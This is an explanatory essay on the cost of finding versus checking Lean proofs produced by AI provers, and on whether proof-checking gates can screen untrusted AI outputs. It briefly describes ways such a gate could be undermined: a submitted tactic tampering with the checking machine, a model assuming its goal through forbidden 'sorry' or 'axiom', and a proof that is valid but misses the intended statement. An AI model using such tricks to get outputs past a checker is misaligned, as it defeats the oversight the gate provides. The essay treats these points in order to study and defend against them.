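# The Cost of Finding and of Checking Machine-Generated Proofs

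## How a formal proof is produced and checked

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Lean is a proof assistant and programming language whose users share a library of formalised mathematics called Mathlib. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), says in the talk *Lean* that Mathlib has more than 200,000 theorems and that every AI system to have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs used Lean.

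AI systems that write formal proofs make possible a safeguard called a gate, which lets an output through only if an attached formal proof passes a checker. The output might be a theorem, or a program whose proof shows that it meets its specification. Nobody has to trust the system that produced the proof, since a wrong proof fails the check.

Whether it is practical to screen outputs with a proof checker depends heavily on how much computation each check takes, because the checker runs on every output, including those it rejects. Checking a million outputs on one processor core takes about 280 core-hours at one second per check, and a million core-hours at one hour per check. Finding each proof also takes resources, and an output without a proof is rejected however good it is.

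At least one tool of this kind already exists. The nonprofit that develops Lean built Comparator, originally to support a series of competitions for AI systems. Its Reservoir page describes it as a judge for Lean proofs. The user states the theorem, someone else submits a claimed proof, and Comparator accepts or rejects it.

### From tactic script to kernel verdict

Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a chapter in an online textbook, opens with a theorem much like this one:

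```
theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line is the statement that "a and b and a" holds, given propositions `a` and `b`, a proof `ha` of `a`, and a proof `hb` of `b`. Everything after `by` is a tactic script. A tactic is a command that builds part of the proof, and Lean keeps a list of the goals still to be proved as it runs them. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of both, so applying it replaces the original goal with two smaller ones, `a` and `b ∧ a`. `exact ha` proves the first. The second `And.intro` splits `b ∧ a` in the same way, and the last two lines prove the two remaining goals.

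The script is a recipe, and the proof itself is what comes out of it. In Lean a proposition is a type, in roughly the sense in which "whole number" is the type of 3, and a proof of the proposition is an expression of that type. This expression is the proof term. Written out in full, the term for `sandwich` is

```
fun (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) =>
  @And.intro a (b ∧ a) ha (@And.intro b a hb ha)
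```

Elaboration turns the source text into this term. *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory* (de Moura, Avigad and colleagues, 2015) describes it as passing from a partially specified expression to a completely precise one. The script did not specify that the outer `And.intro` joins `a` to `b ∧ a`; the elaborator inferred this and added it. It fills in such details everywhere. In `Real.sin x + 1`, an example from *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025), it replaces the plus sign with a general addition function that takes extra arguments, including the types involved and the definition of addition that applies to them. Elaboration also includes running tactics, so any search a tactic performs happens at this stage.

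Lean then passes the finished term to the kernel, a small trusted program that works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. For `sandwich`, the kernel can start with the inner part, where `@And.intro b a` takes a proof of `b` and a proof of `a`. `hb` and `ha` are those proofs, so the inner part has type `b ∧ a`. The outer part takes a proof of `a` and a proof of `b ∧ a`, and it has both, so the whole term has the type that the theorem states and the kernel accepts it. If `hb` and `ha` were swapped in the inner part, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term.

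The two types do not have to be written identically, as long as they compute to the same thing. Checking a short term can therefore sometimes require a long calculation, and proof by reflection deliberately uses this. The kernel's job is otherwise deliberately narrow. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, it does not run tactics or fill in missing arguments, which the elaborator should already have supplied.

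*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, explains that tactics don't need to be trusted. A tactic may be enormous or buggy, but it still has to produce a term in the kernel's language, and the kernel rejects the term if it is wrong.

Tactic scripts exist because terms are, in the words of *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), "lengthy and unwieldy for all but the simplest propositions". The growth in length is visible even in tiny examples. The second row below comes from mathlib's *tactic.show_term* page, written for the older Lean 3, and proves `P ∧ R` from `h₁ : Q → P`, `h₂ : R` and `h₃ : R → Q`.

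| Script | Term it produces |
|---|---|
| `exact ⟨ha, hb, ha⟩` | `fun (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) => @And.intro a (b ∧ a) ha (@And.intro b a hb ha)` |
| `tauto` | `⟨h₁ (h₃ h₂), eq.mpr rfl h₂⟩` |

`tauto` searches for a proof by propositional logic. The term it produces contains `eq.mpr rfl h₂`, which converts `h₂` along a trivial equality, where a person would just write `h₂`. The second term is also larger than it looks, because Lean hides most inserted arguments when it prints. In *How to view the proof term generated by a tactic?*, Fishman (2025) pasted a printed term back into a file, and Lean did not accept it as a proof.

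The length of a term written out in full is a poor guide to the time Lean's kernel needs to check it. In *huge expressions*, a thread on Lean's chat forum, Paulino (2025) asked about a single theorem whose term came to around 28 billion nodes, although his machine checked it in a second or two. That figure treated the term as a tree and counted a repeated part every time it appeared. Lean stores a repeated part once and points to it, and counted that way the term has 6,967 nodes.

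### What the verdict covers

A passed check shows that the formal statement was proved, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats these as separate questions, and Reservoir gives an example of a valid proof that misses the author's intent. Suppose a challenge asks the solver for a proposition `X` and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when `X` does. The challenge's author wants `X` to be "true" or "false", which would settle the hypothesis. A solver can instead define `X` as the Riemann hypothesis itself and give a valid one-line proof.

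Checking cannot fix this, so someone has to read the statement. De Moura expects that task to remain with humans even when AI drafts the specifications. The compute figures for search and checking do not include the effort of this reading.

### Two ways to search

The simpler way to find a proof with a language model is to ask for all of it at once. The model reads the statement and writes a complete script, which Lean accepts or rejects. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) expresses this as a score of 1 if the text passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. If the score is 0, the system samples another script. Many systems also show the model why its attempt failed. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computational and applied mathematics, the follow-up prompt contains the previous attempt and the compiler's error messages and asks for a corrected proof.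 It also forbids certain commands, such as `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and `axiom`, which would let the model assume what it has to prove.

Researchers usually report such experiments as pass@k, the share of problems solved when a system may make k attempts at each. If every attempt at some problem succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

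1 − (1 − s)^k

and the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/s. With s at 1%, one attempt solves the problem 1% of the time and a hundred attempts solve it about 63% of the time. Real benchmarks mix easy and hopeless problems. If s is 5% on half of them and zero on the other half, pass@100 is already just under 50%, and more attempts add almost nothing.

Pass@k also doesn't measure cost, though people sometimes read it that way. An attempt may be five hundred tokens long (the word fragments in which a model writes) or fifty thousand, and it isn't obvious whether a round of repair counts as a new attempt. Calculating a search cost from k requires knowing how long the attempts were and what hardware they ran on.

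The other approach builds the proof one tactic at a time. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) trained a model to predict the next tactic from the current goals, using human-written steps from Mathlib as examples. At each point the model proposes several tactics and Lean tries them. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes how a program applies a tactic to the current proof state and Lean returns either a new state or an error. The search program keeps a tree of the states it has reached and decides which to extend next. For `sandwich`, trying `exact hb` as the first step would fail at once, while `apply And.intro` would create two goals, both of which the search has to prove.

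Tree search gets more out of each call to Lean, but it makes a great many calls. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) even ran the kernel's type checker after every tactic, because tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs that the kernel must catch. The two approaches have since become less distinct. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* samples whole proofs but also collects Lean's feedback on each tactic, so a failed proof still provides information about which steps were sound.

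Lean runs many times before a candidate proof is ready for final checking. These runs count toward the search cost, which is all the compute used to obtain a proof of one statement, including failed attempts. The search cost does not include training the model.

Stronger tactics shift some of the search from the model to the tactic. de Moura argues that when `grind`, a recent automated tactic, closes a goal in one step instead of fifty, the model's search tree shrinks dramatically. That seems right, though he gives no measurement of it in his talk. But `grind` repeats its own search each time anyone elaborates the script.

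### Kernel check, source check, build

"Checking" can refer to quite different amounts of work. The smallest is a kernel check, in which the kernel goes through an existing proof term without running any tactics. The tool lean4checker does this with the terms Lean saves to disk after processing a file. By default it can accept trusted libraries without replaying them, and an extra option makes it replay those too. Programs written independently of Lean's kernel can do the same job on exported terms, and Comparator can run one of them, nanoda, as a second check.

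A source check starts from the proof script. Lean has to elaborate the script, running every tactic and every search inside a tactic, before the kernel can check the proof. Models nearly always submit proofs as text, which requires a source check.

Building a library takes still more computation. A proof that uses Mathlib needs Mathlib in processed form, and someone who starts from nothing has to process all of it. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that processing Mathlib's more than 9,000 files took 9 minutes 30 seconds on a large server with about 23 cores busy, or roughly 3.6 CPU-hours. Most users download the processed library instead, and anyone who does build it can reuse the result for every later proof.

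Published figures do not always separate elaboration from kernel checking. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) reports that its largest checks can take hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but notes that these measurements are for compiling whole files. They do not show how much time or memory the kernel used on any one theorem. Elapsed time does not separate the two steps either, because Lean now runs them in parallel.

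Which of these checks a gate runs depends on the form of the submission. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones, because a tactic is a program and can do anything a program can, including tampering with the machine that runs it. Comparator therefore starts with a source check, compiling the submission inside a sandbox. It then exports the resulting terms, confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the kernel check by replaying everything through the kernel. If the submission is already compiled, Comparator can skip recompiling it, which avoids most of the elaboration. The time saved depends on how the total divides between elaboration and the kernel.

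### Units of cost

The resources used for search and checking are reported in several units. A CPU-hour is one processor core working for an hour, and an accelerator-day is one AI chip, such as a GPU, working for a day. Output tokens count the text a model writes, but they are a poor measure of compute unless the model's size is known. Dollars allow different kinds of resources to be compared, but the amounts depend on whose prices are used and when. Elapsed time is the time from start to finish, and it falls when machines are added even if the total work stays the same.

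The cost ratio is search cost divided by checking cost, with both in the same unit. The choice of unit matters. In an invented example, a prover runs for three hours on 8 accelerators while 64 CPU cores run Lean on its attempts. The search uses 24 accelerator-hours and 192 CPU-hours, which cost $81.60 at $3 per accelerator-hour and 5 cents per CPU-hour. The kernel check of the final proof takes 3 seconds on one core, the source check takes 90 seconds on one core, and a build with all dependencies takes 10 minutes on 24 cores.

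| Meaning of "checking" | Ratio in elapsed time | Ratio in CPU-hours | Ratio in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel check | 3,600 | 230,400 | about 1,960,000 |
| Source check | 120 | 7,680 | about 65,000 |
| Build with dependencies | 18 | 48 | about 410 |

For the same proof, the ratio of search cost to checking cost can be 18 or nearly two million, depending on the measure, and every ratio in the table is calculated correctly. The elapsed-time ratio is low because the search ran on many machines at once, while most of the checks ran on a single core. The CPU-hours column leaves out the accelerators, which account for most of the bill. Output tokens would give no ratio, since a checker produces none, so a search cost reported only in tokens can't be compared with the cost of a check without a price or a hardware figure.

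## Three views on whether checking is cheap enough for a gate

The argument for proof-checking gates is older than language models that write proofs. Finding a proof is hard and checking one is easy, so an untrusted system can find the proof and a small trusted program can decide whether to accept it. One can doubt this because some checks are slow, or accept that checks are fast and ask who does the rest of the work.

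### Checking is nearly free

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) built a gate for operating systems. (The kernel here is the core of an operating system, not Lean's kernel.) They called the method proof-carrying code because each program comes with a formal proof that it is safe to run. Their main test case was the packet filter, a small routine that selects which incoming network packets to deliver to an application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system, where a faulty or malicious one could do a lot of damage.

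The operating system first publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may branch only forwards (so it always finishes), and must leave certain registers alone. A fixed procedure then turns the filter's machine code into a logical formula called the safety predicate. If the formula is true, no run of the filter breaks the policy.

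Each instruction that accesses memory adds a condition to this formula. For example, an instruction that loads the 8 bytes at offset 8 of the packet adds the condition that this location is readable. The policy lets filters assume that every packet has at least 64 bytes, and that every offset below the packet's length is readable if it is a multiple of 8. Offset 8 is a multiple of 8 and is below 64, so the condition holds.

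The filter's author proves the whole predicate and sends the proof with the code. The operating system recomputes the predicate from the code it received and checks the proof against it. Tampering with the code usually changes the predicate, so the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and timed the checks on a 175 MHz workstation.

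| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) | Memory to check (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code, and the checker took up about five pages of C. The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee admitted was a toy, found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. Finding a proof therefore took between 2,000 and 13,000 times as long as checking it, assuming that the prover and the checker ran on similar machines. This range applies only to programs without loops and leaves out the time people spent adding facts about arithmetic to the prover. For a 39-instruction checksum routine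 with a loop, checking still took just 3.6 milliseconds, but Necula and Lee had to hand-write the loop invariant, a fact that holds on every pass through the loop.

Even these checks were slow compared with the filters, which needed well under a microsecond per packet. They still saved time overall because the operating system checks a filter once and then runs it on every packet. The usual alternative at the time interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as it ran. Compared with that method, the TCP filter made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets. Compared with machine code with built-in run-time tests, it took 28,000 packets, about half a minute of traffic on the measured network.

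Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, states the general principle that the code's producer can use computationally intensive analysis, brute-force search or human help without adding work for the receiver. He bases this on the intuition that checking proofs is "believed to be much easier" than generating them. The word "believed" is appropriate because his evidence was a handful of small programs.

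In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a similar arrangement for advanced AI. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and data centre chips would not operate without a proof of safety, and some of the checking would happen in real time. They describe proofs as "cheap to check with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". A proof is a string of symbols, they argue, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the permitted length, while a checker only has to read one candidate. Their example, a checker for another proof system called Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python and, they say, runs in linear time.

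They also expect search to require less computation as AI systems learn to split proofs into parts. Two separate searches through 2²⁰ candidates cover about two million strings in total, while one search through 2⁴⁰ candidates covers about a trillion.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a verifier approve every output of an AI system before it affects the world. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Formal proofs reach level 9, and level 10 adds the requirement that people can read and check the proof. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs. A proof is much harder to find than to check, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's seventeen authors, so it isn't independent support for their view.

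Being only a few hundred lines long is a good reason to trust a checker, but it isn't evidence of speed, since a short program can run for a long time. Metamath's checker is fast because a Metamath proof spells out its steps, so the checker has almost nothing to work out. Lean's kernel accepts much more compressed proofs and has to work out more itself, so Metamath's linear running time doesn't carry over to Lean.

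### Checking is cheap within limits

People who use proof assistants every day run into slow checks. Buzzard (2024), a mathematician who works in Lean, asked other users about a declaration whose proofs ran fairly quickly, but the kernel then spent 27.6 seconds on a single step. Floris van Doorn suspected a "heavy rfl". The proof `rfl` establishes an equation by making the checker compute both sides until they agree, so this one-word proof can require a computation of any length. Kim Morrison warned that even external profiling tools show very little of what the kernel is doing.

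Buzzard's example supports a serious objection to gates, though he only wanted help with a slow file and wasn't arguing about them. How long a check takes depends on what the proof makes the kernel do, and you can't tell that from the length of the statement or the script.

Automation could make proofs slower to check. A tactic may build a term whose type matches the required one only after computation, and the kernel may have to unfold many definitions to confirm the match. A person who notices the delay can rewrite the proof, but a model trained only to get proofs accepted isn't rewarded for making them faster to check.

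Checking time for the same proof can also vary widely with the software. In *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, RexWang (2025) reported a short proof that took seconds in earlier versions of Lean and about 84 seconds from version 4.22 on. A page of timings for independent checkers, *Test "perf/irrelevance-before-evaluation"*, lists 31 milliseconds for one checker and 52 seconds for another on the same test.

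Necula had already met the underlying difficulty in 1997. He wrote his proofs in a formal language called LF, in which checking has an exponential worst case. He traced this to matching by computation, which logicians call definitional equality. He therefore restricted the computation a proof could require by using a less expressive fragment of LF, in which the checker does only limited, local simplification. Lean restricts this computation much less.

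Defenders of gates can reasonably answer that half a minute is very little beside a search that took days, and that a gate can reject any proof that takes too long to check. Rejecting a proof never lets a bad output through, but it can discard a good one. Necula and Lee's producers could avoid this by inserting a run-time test into a program to make its safety easier to prove, but mathematicians can't do the same to a theorem without changing what it states.

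### The check is the wrong cost to look at

The objection to considering only the work of checking is not a particular author's stated position, though advocates of gates supply some of its premises. Someone has to find a proof for every output that a gate lets through. A gate therefore adds the work of searching for proofs and running all the checks.

Suppose that writing one attempt at a proof costs 2 cents, checking it costs a tenth of a cent, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. An accepted proof then costs $21 on average, $20 for writing and $1 for checks. The gate's own check of the finished proof adds a tenth of a cent. Finding the proof costs 21,000 times as much as that final check, so the gate is cheap by comparison, but this ratio does not reduce the $21 spent on finding the proof.

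Some searches also fail. If the system finds proofs for 80% of outputs at $21 each and gives up on the rest after spending $100 on each, there is one failed search for every four accepted outputs. That adds $25 to the cost of each accepted output, bringing it to $46.

The dollar spent on checks during the search counts against the view that checking is nearly free. Within each attempt, writing costs only 20 times as much as checking. The ratio of 21,000 comes from dividing the cost of a thousand attempts by the cost of one check. If each check cost 10 cents, an accepted proof would cost $120, so slow checks can make a search far more expensive even when the final check costs little by comparison.

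Advocates of gates recognise that proofs take a lot of work to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees for even relatively simple properties of software currently impose a very high burden. They also warn of a "safety tax", an incentive for developers to skip safety measures that cost too much. They hope to spread the effort over time, because once good specifications and scalable methods exist, verifying each new AI system should take much less work. Necula similarly noted that a program needs only one proof, however often it runs. This helps much more with a packet filter that processes a thousand packets a second than with an output that someone uses once.

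Tegmark and Omohundro are willing to accept the expense. They ask whether ensuring human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. That reasoning may be right for nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, which they want to secure first, but it doesn't justify the cost of a gate on everyday outputs.

The strength of the objection depends on who has to do the computation. An operating system that receives code from strangers only has to check the proofs, while a company that runs both the prover and the gate must also find them.

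### Why complexity theory doesn't settle the matter

Complexity theory seems to support the gate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a polynomial-length certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One such problem is whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length in a simple logical system, where the proof is the certificate and the length limit counts as part of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution. If they are right, finding a certificate is sometimes hard even though checking one is easy in general.

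But the time limit is polynomial in the length of the certificate, which can be far longer than the statement it proves. Necula and Lee warned that their proofs could grow exponentially with the size of the program, especially if it has long sequences of conditionals. Thirty conditionals in a row can give about a billion paths, and a proof that treats each path separately is correspondingly long. Stating an invariant after each conditional can reduce this to sixty short paths, but someone has to find the invariants.

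In any consistent system that contains basic arithmetic, no program can take any provable statement and compute a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, another program could try every string up to that limit and so decide which statements are provable, which logicians have shown is impossible. Even a linear-time check can be slow if the certificate is big enough. Reading a petabyte at one gigabyte per second takes more than eleven days.

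In dependent type theory, the family of logics that includes Lean's, checking can take more than polynomial time in the length of the proof, because it can include running a computation. For example, a function `f` could take a number n, count to 2ⁿ one step at a time, and then return 0. The statement `f 60 = 0` has the proof `rfl`, but a checker that carries out the count at a billion steps per second would need about 36 years to check it. Changing 60 to 61 doubles the time without lengthening the proof.

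Faster-growing functions make the gap between proof length and checking time arbitrarily large. In Lean's logic, no algorithm can always decide whether two expressions are definitionally equal. The kernel uses a procedure that works well on the proofs people normally write but isn't guaranteed to work on others.

Finding the proof of `f 60 = 0` takes almost no work, since anyone can type `rfl`. Checking it takes far more work than finding it, whereas a gate relies on the reverse. Complexity theory also doesn't guarantee that any given proof will be hard to find. Its hardness results usually concern the worst case over a whole class of problems, and a model may find many useful proofs on its first attempt.

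### Where the views part

Theory allows almost any ratio between the effort of finding a proof and the effort of checking it, so the disagreement is about measurement, starting with how large the ratio is. A ratio of several thousand for packet filters is weak evidence about systems that spend days of accelerator time on one theorem. The search budgets and checking times that developers published from 2024 to 2026 are much better evidence.

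Even if finding an ordinary proof takes far more work than checking it, that gap might not hold for proofs that use heavy automation or make the checker compute. The very large machine-written proofs of 2026 test the effect of automation, and proofs by reflection show what happens when the kernel has to run a program. SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical formulas, test the effect of certificate length, since some of their certificates run to terabytes.

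People can agree on all these timings and still disagree about which checks to count. Someone who receives a finished proof may care only about the last kernel check. Someone training a prover must run a source check on nearly every attempt, and training throughput figures show how much that matters.

Worst-case checking time matters most for a gate that accepts proofs from strangers. A researcher checking her own results can let a slow proof run overnight, but a public gate has to limit the time spent on each submission. How many correct proofs that limit rejects depends on how often honest provers produce very slow ones. Timings of slow proofs and rival checkers give some idea of how often that happens.

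## What finding a proof costs: reported search compute from 2024 to 2026

Developers report search effort in attempts, accelerator time or dollars. For an easy problem, the arithmetic for converting attempts into compute is short enough to do by hand.

### An easy problem

Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) writes 32 candidate proofs of 20,000 tokens each, including its reasoning. To generate one token, the model uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition. The search therefore takes about

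32 samples × 20,000 tokens × 2 operations × 32 billion parameters ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so the search would take 41 seconds at that speed. Chips rarely come close to their peak when generating text because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. At 10% of peak, the search takes about 7 minutes and costs about 34 cents at $3 per accelerator-hour. This estimate omits the extra computation needed for attention over a long text. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

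Searching through all 32 samples takes seven minutes, about 40 times as long as a ten-second source check. If the first sample is correct, the search takes 13 seconds, only three seconds longer than the check. The ratio in dollars is larger, about 2,500 for all 32 samples, because a CPU core costs much less than an accelerator. Both ratios are far below the million or more that a hard theorem can produce.

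*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, solved 96.3% of miniF2F, a relatively easy benchmark of high-school competition problems. AlphaProof used an average of two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

Proofs about software can be cheap too, which matters more for a gate on programs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a program-verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. A second run, which tried a cheaper model first, proved the whole benchmark for a third of the cost. The verifier's developers don't yet know how well these results carry over to checking their customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

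### What developers report

Results published in 2024 show that drawing many more samples raised scores only a little. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, limited each sample to 2,048 tokens and measured the miniF2F score at different sample counts. The model solved 50.0% of the problems with 32 samples per problem, 54.9% with 3,200, and 60.2% with 102,400.

A tree search did slightly better. When a proof failed, the system cut it off at the first error, kept the part that worked, and had the model continue from there or from an earlier point. It favoured attempts that reached proof states it had not seen before. With up to 204,800 generations per problem, this method solved 63.5%, which is 13.5 percentage points more than 32 samples without tree search. It used up to 6,400 times as many generations.

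The most useful common test for later systems is PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Many of the results below come from its leaderboard as of January 2026, which *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces. Most of the later results come from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which compares the costs of a prover of the same name, built at Meta, with those of its rivals. A dash marks a result reported without a figure for model size or compute.

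| System | Date | Model or its size | Search budget per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-7B-Distill | 2025 | 7 billion parameters | 192 attempts | PutnamBench, 10 of 672 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | — | 1,024 attempts | PutnamBench, 47 of 672 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | — | 184 attempts | PutnamBench, 86 of 672 |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | — | "medium" | PutnamBench, 329 of 672 |
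| Hilbert | 2025 | — | 1,840 attempts on average | PutnamBench, 462 of 672 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 2025 | — | 10 days on one H20 GPU | PutnamBench, 581 of 672 |
| AlphaProof | 2025 | 3 billion parameters | 500 TPU-days on average | 56.1% of 189 held-out PutnamBench problems |
| Aristotle | 2025 | — | — | Putnam 2025, 10 of 12 |
| Goedel-Architect | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | up to 4 runs, about $1.47 | PutnamBench, 597 of 672 |
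| h1 | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about $1.08 | PutnamBench, 598 of 672 |
| h1 | 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about $17.86 | PutnamBench, 672 of 672 |
| Aleph Prover | 2026 | — | about $74 | PutnamBench, 672 of 672 |
| AxiomProver | 2026 | — | — | International Mathematical Olympiad 2026, 6 of 6 |

Only some of these budgets can be converted into compute. The leaderboard lists the number of attempts for Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 but no token counts, and it gives Seed-Prover's budget only as the setting "medium". Hubert and colleagues also list miniF2F scores for Kimina-Prover Preview (80.7%) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (88.9%), without compute budgets. Aristotle's score comes from *MerLean-Prover* (2026), a paper on a rival system.

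Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, has a budget of ten GPU-days per problem, about 2,000 times the seven minutes of the worked example. Seed-Prover's developers published no dollar figure, but *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates the price at $168 per problem at April 2026 rates. That estimate covers the full budget, so a problem solved on the first day should cost much less.

Attempt counts have become even harder to interpret now that provers work as agents, which edit a proof and run Lean many times before they finish. In one attempt, Goedel-Architect can revise its proof plan up to 16 times, and AxProverBase can work for up to 50 rounds. Moalla and colleagues point out that both systems' attempts count as pass@1.

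### AlphaProof and the price of the next proof

AlphaProof has the most complete published record of search compute. It builds proofs by tree search, guided by a network that suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. When a goal splits into several parts, AlphaProof tends to work on the part that looks hardest.

Hubert and colleagues tested it on formal-IMO, a set of 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry. They break the scores down by subject in the supplement.

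| Average compute per problem | Multiple of the smallest budget | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 1 | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 360 | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 36,000 | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 360,000 | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% |

To calculate compute per problem, Hubert and colleagues divided all the TPU time used in the evaluation by the number of problems, solved or not. This is the right way to count because it includes failures. The figures exclude training before the evaluation, and there is no figure for Lean's CPU time.

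The proofs found only at larger budgets took far more compute than the averages indicate. At the smallest budget, AlphaProof solved a third of the problems, so each solution took about 6 TPU-minutes on average. Raising the budget to 12 TPU-hours added 10.5 percentage points. Dividing the extra compute by the extra solutions gives nearly 5 TPU-days per additional problem solved. The same calculation gives about 485 TPU-days per additional problem at the third budget and about 10,000 TPU-days, or 28 years on one chip, at the largest.

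The compute needed to find a proof therefore varies by a factor of more than two million within a single benchmark, with the same prover. These figures are averages over groups of problems, so individual problems vary more. Checking times would have to rise by a similar factor for the ratio of finding to checking to stay constant. A harder theorem may well have a longer proof, but there is no obvious reason why the proof should take two million times as long to check.

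Difficulty also depends on the subject. Even with its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved only a fifth of the combinatorics problems, less than half the share of algebra problems it solved in two TPU-minutes.

### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof uses the two larger compute budgets for test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system on the results of its own attempts, normally before anyone uses the system. AlphaProof continues this training while it works on a particular problem.

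First, a language model writes variants of the target problem, including simpler versions, more general versions, and lemmas that might help with a proof. A separate program creates more by systematically changing the problem's assumptions and goals. Lean discards variants that aren't valid statements, and the most promising of the rest are used to generate new ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

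A copy of AlphaProof's network then tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target itself. Each success becomes training data, so the network improves at similar problems. An attempt starts with a small search limit, which doubles with each recent failure on the same statement. Once the system proves the target, it stops working on the variants.

This is technically training, but it belongs in the search compute because its purpose is to prove a chosen statement. Lean has to check the variants' proofs along the way, but the recipient of the final proof never sees them, and they don't make the final check longer.

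At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the five problems it attempted, after experts had translated them into Lean. Each solution took two to three days. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) also reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes. This was evidently the geometry problem, which a different program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved in 19 seconds. DeepMind doesn't say how many TPUs AlphaProof used, so these times can't be converted into TPU-days.

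### When training compute counts

AlphaProof's training took about 180,000 TPU-days, excluding the network's general pretraining, for which the paper gives no TPU figure. The main reinforcement learning stage took about 80,000 TPU-days according to the paper, which is the figure press accounts give for AlphaProof's training. Translating about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements took about another 100,000 TPU-days, and fine-tuning on Mathlib took only 10 TPU-days.

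Whether to spread this cost over the problems depends on the decision being made. Someone who already has a trained prover and wants one more proof should leave it out, since the money is already spent. A company deciding whether to build its own prover should include it, and so should anyone comparing a specialised prover with a general model they can rent.

Each problem's share of the training compute depends mostly on how many problems the prover attempts. Spread over a thousand problems, AlphaProof's training comes to 180 TPU-days per problem, far more than a 12-hour search. Over a million problems, it comes to a little over four TPU-hours each. The prover would have to attempt about 130 million problems before the training share fell to two TPU-minutes, the smallest search budget.

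Search can also use more compute than training. The largest run on formal-IMO averaged 500 TPU-days per problem over 258 problems, a total of 129,000 TPU-days, which is more than the whole main reinforcement learning stage used.

When a gate accepts proofs from outside, someone else pays for training. If it relies on a rented model instead, the rental price probably already includes part of that cost. Dollar prices are therefore hard to compare with AlphaProof's TPU-days, which include neither training nor a profit margin.

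### Cheaper search in 2026

The table of provers shows a large fall in cost. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 PutnamBench problems using 1,024 attempts per problem. In 2026, h1 solved 598 problems with an inexpensive open-weight model, at about a dollar per problem.

The model edits a Lean file, and Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors. When the model submits a proof, a separate validator checks it. If the proof fails, another model call summarizes what worked and what didn't, and the first model continues from that summary until it succeeds or the money runs out. One successful attempt ran for 95 hours.

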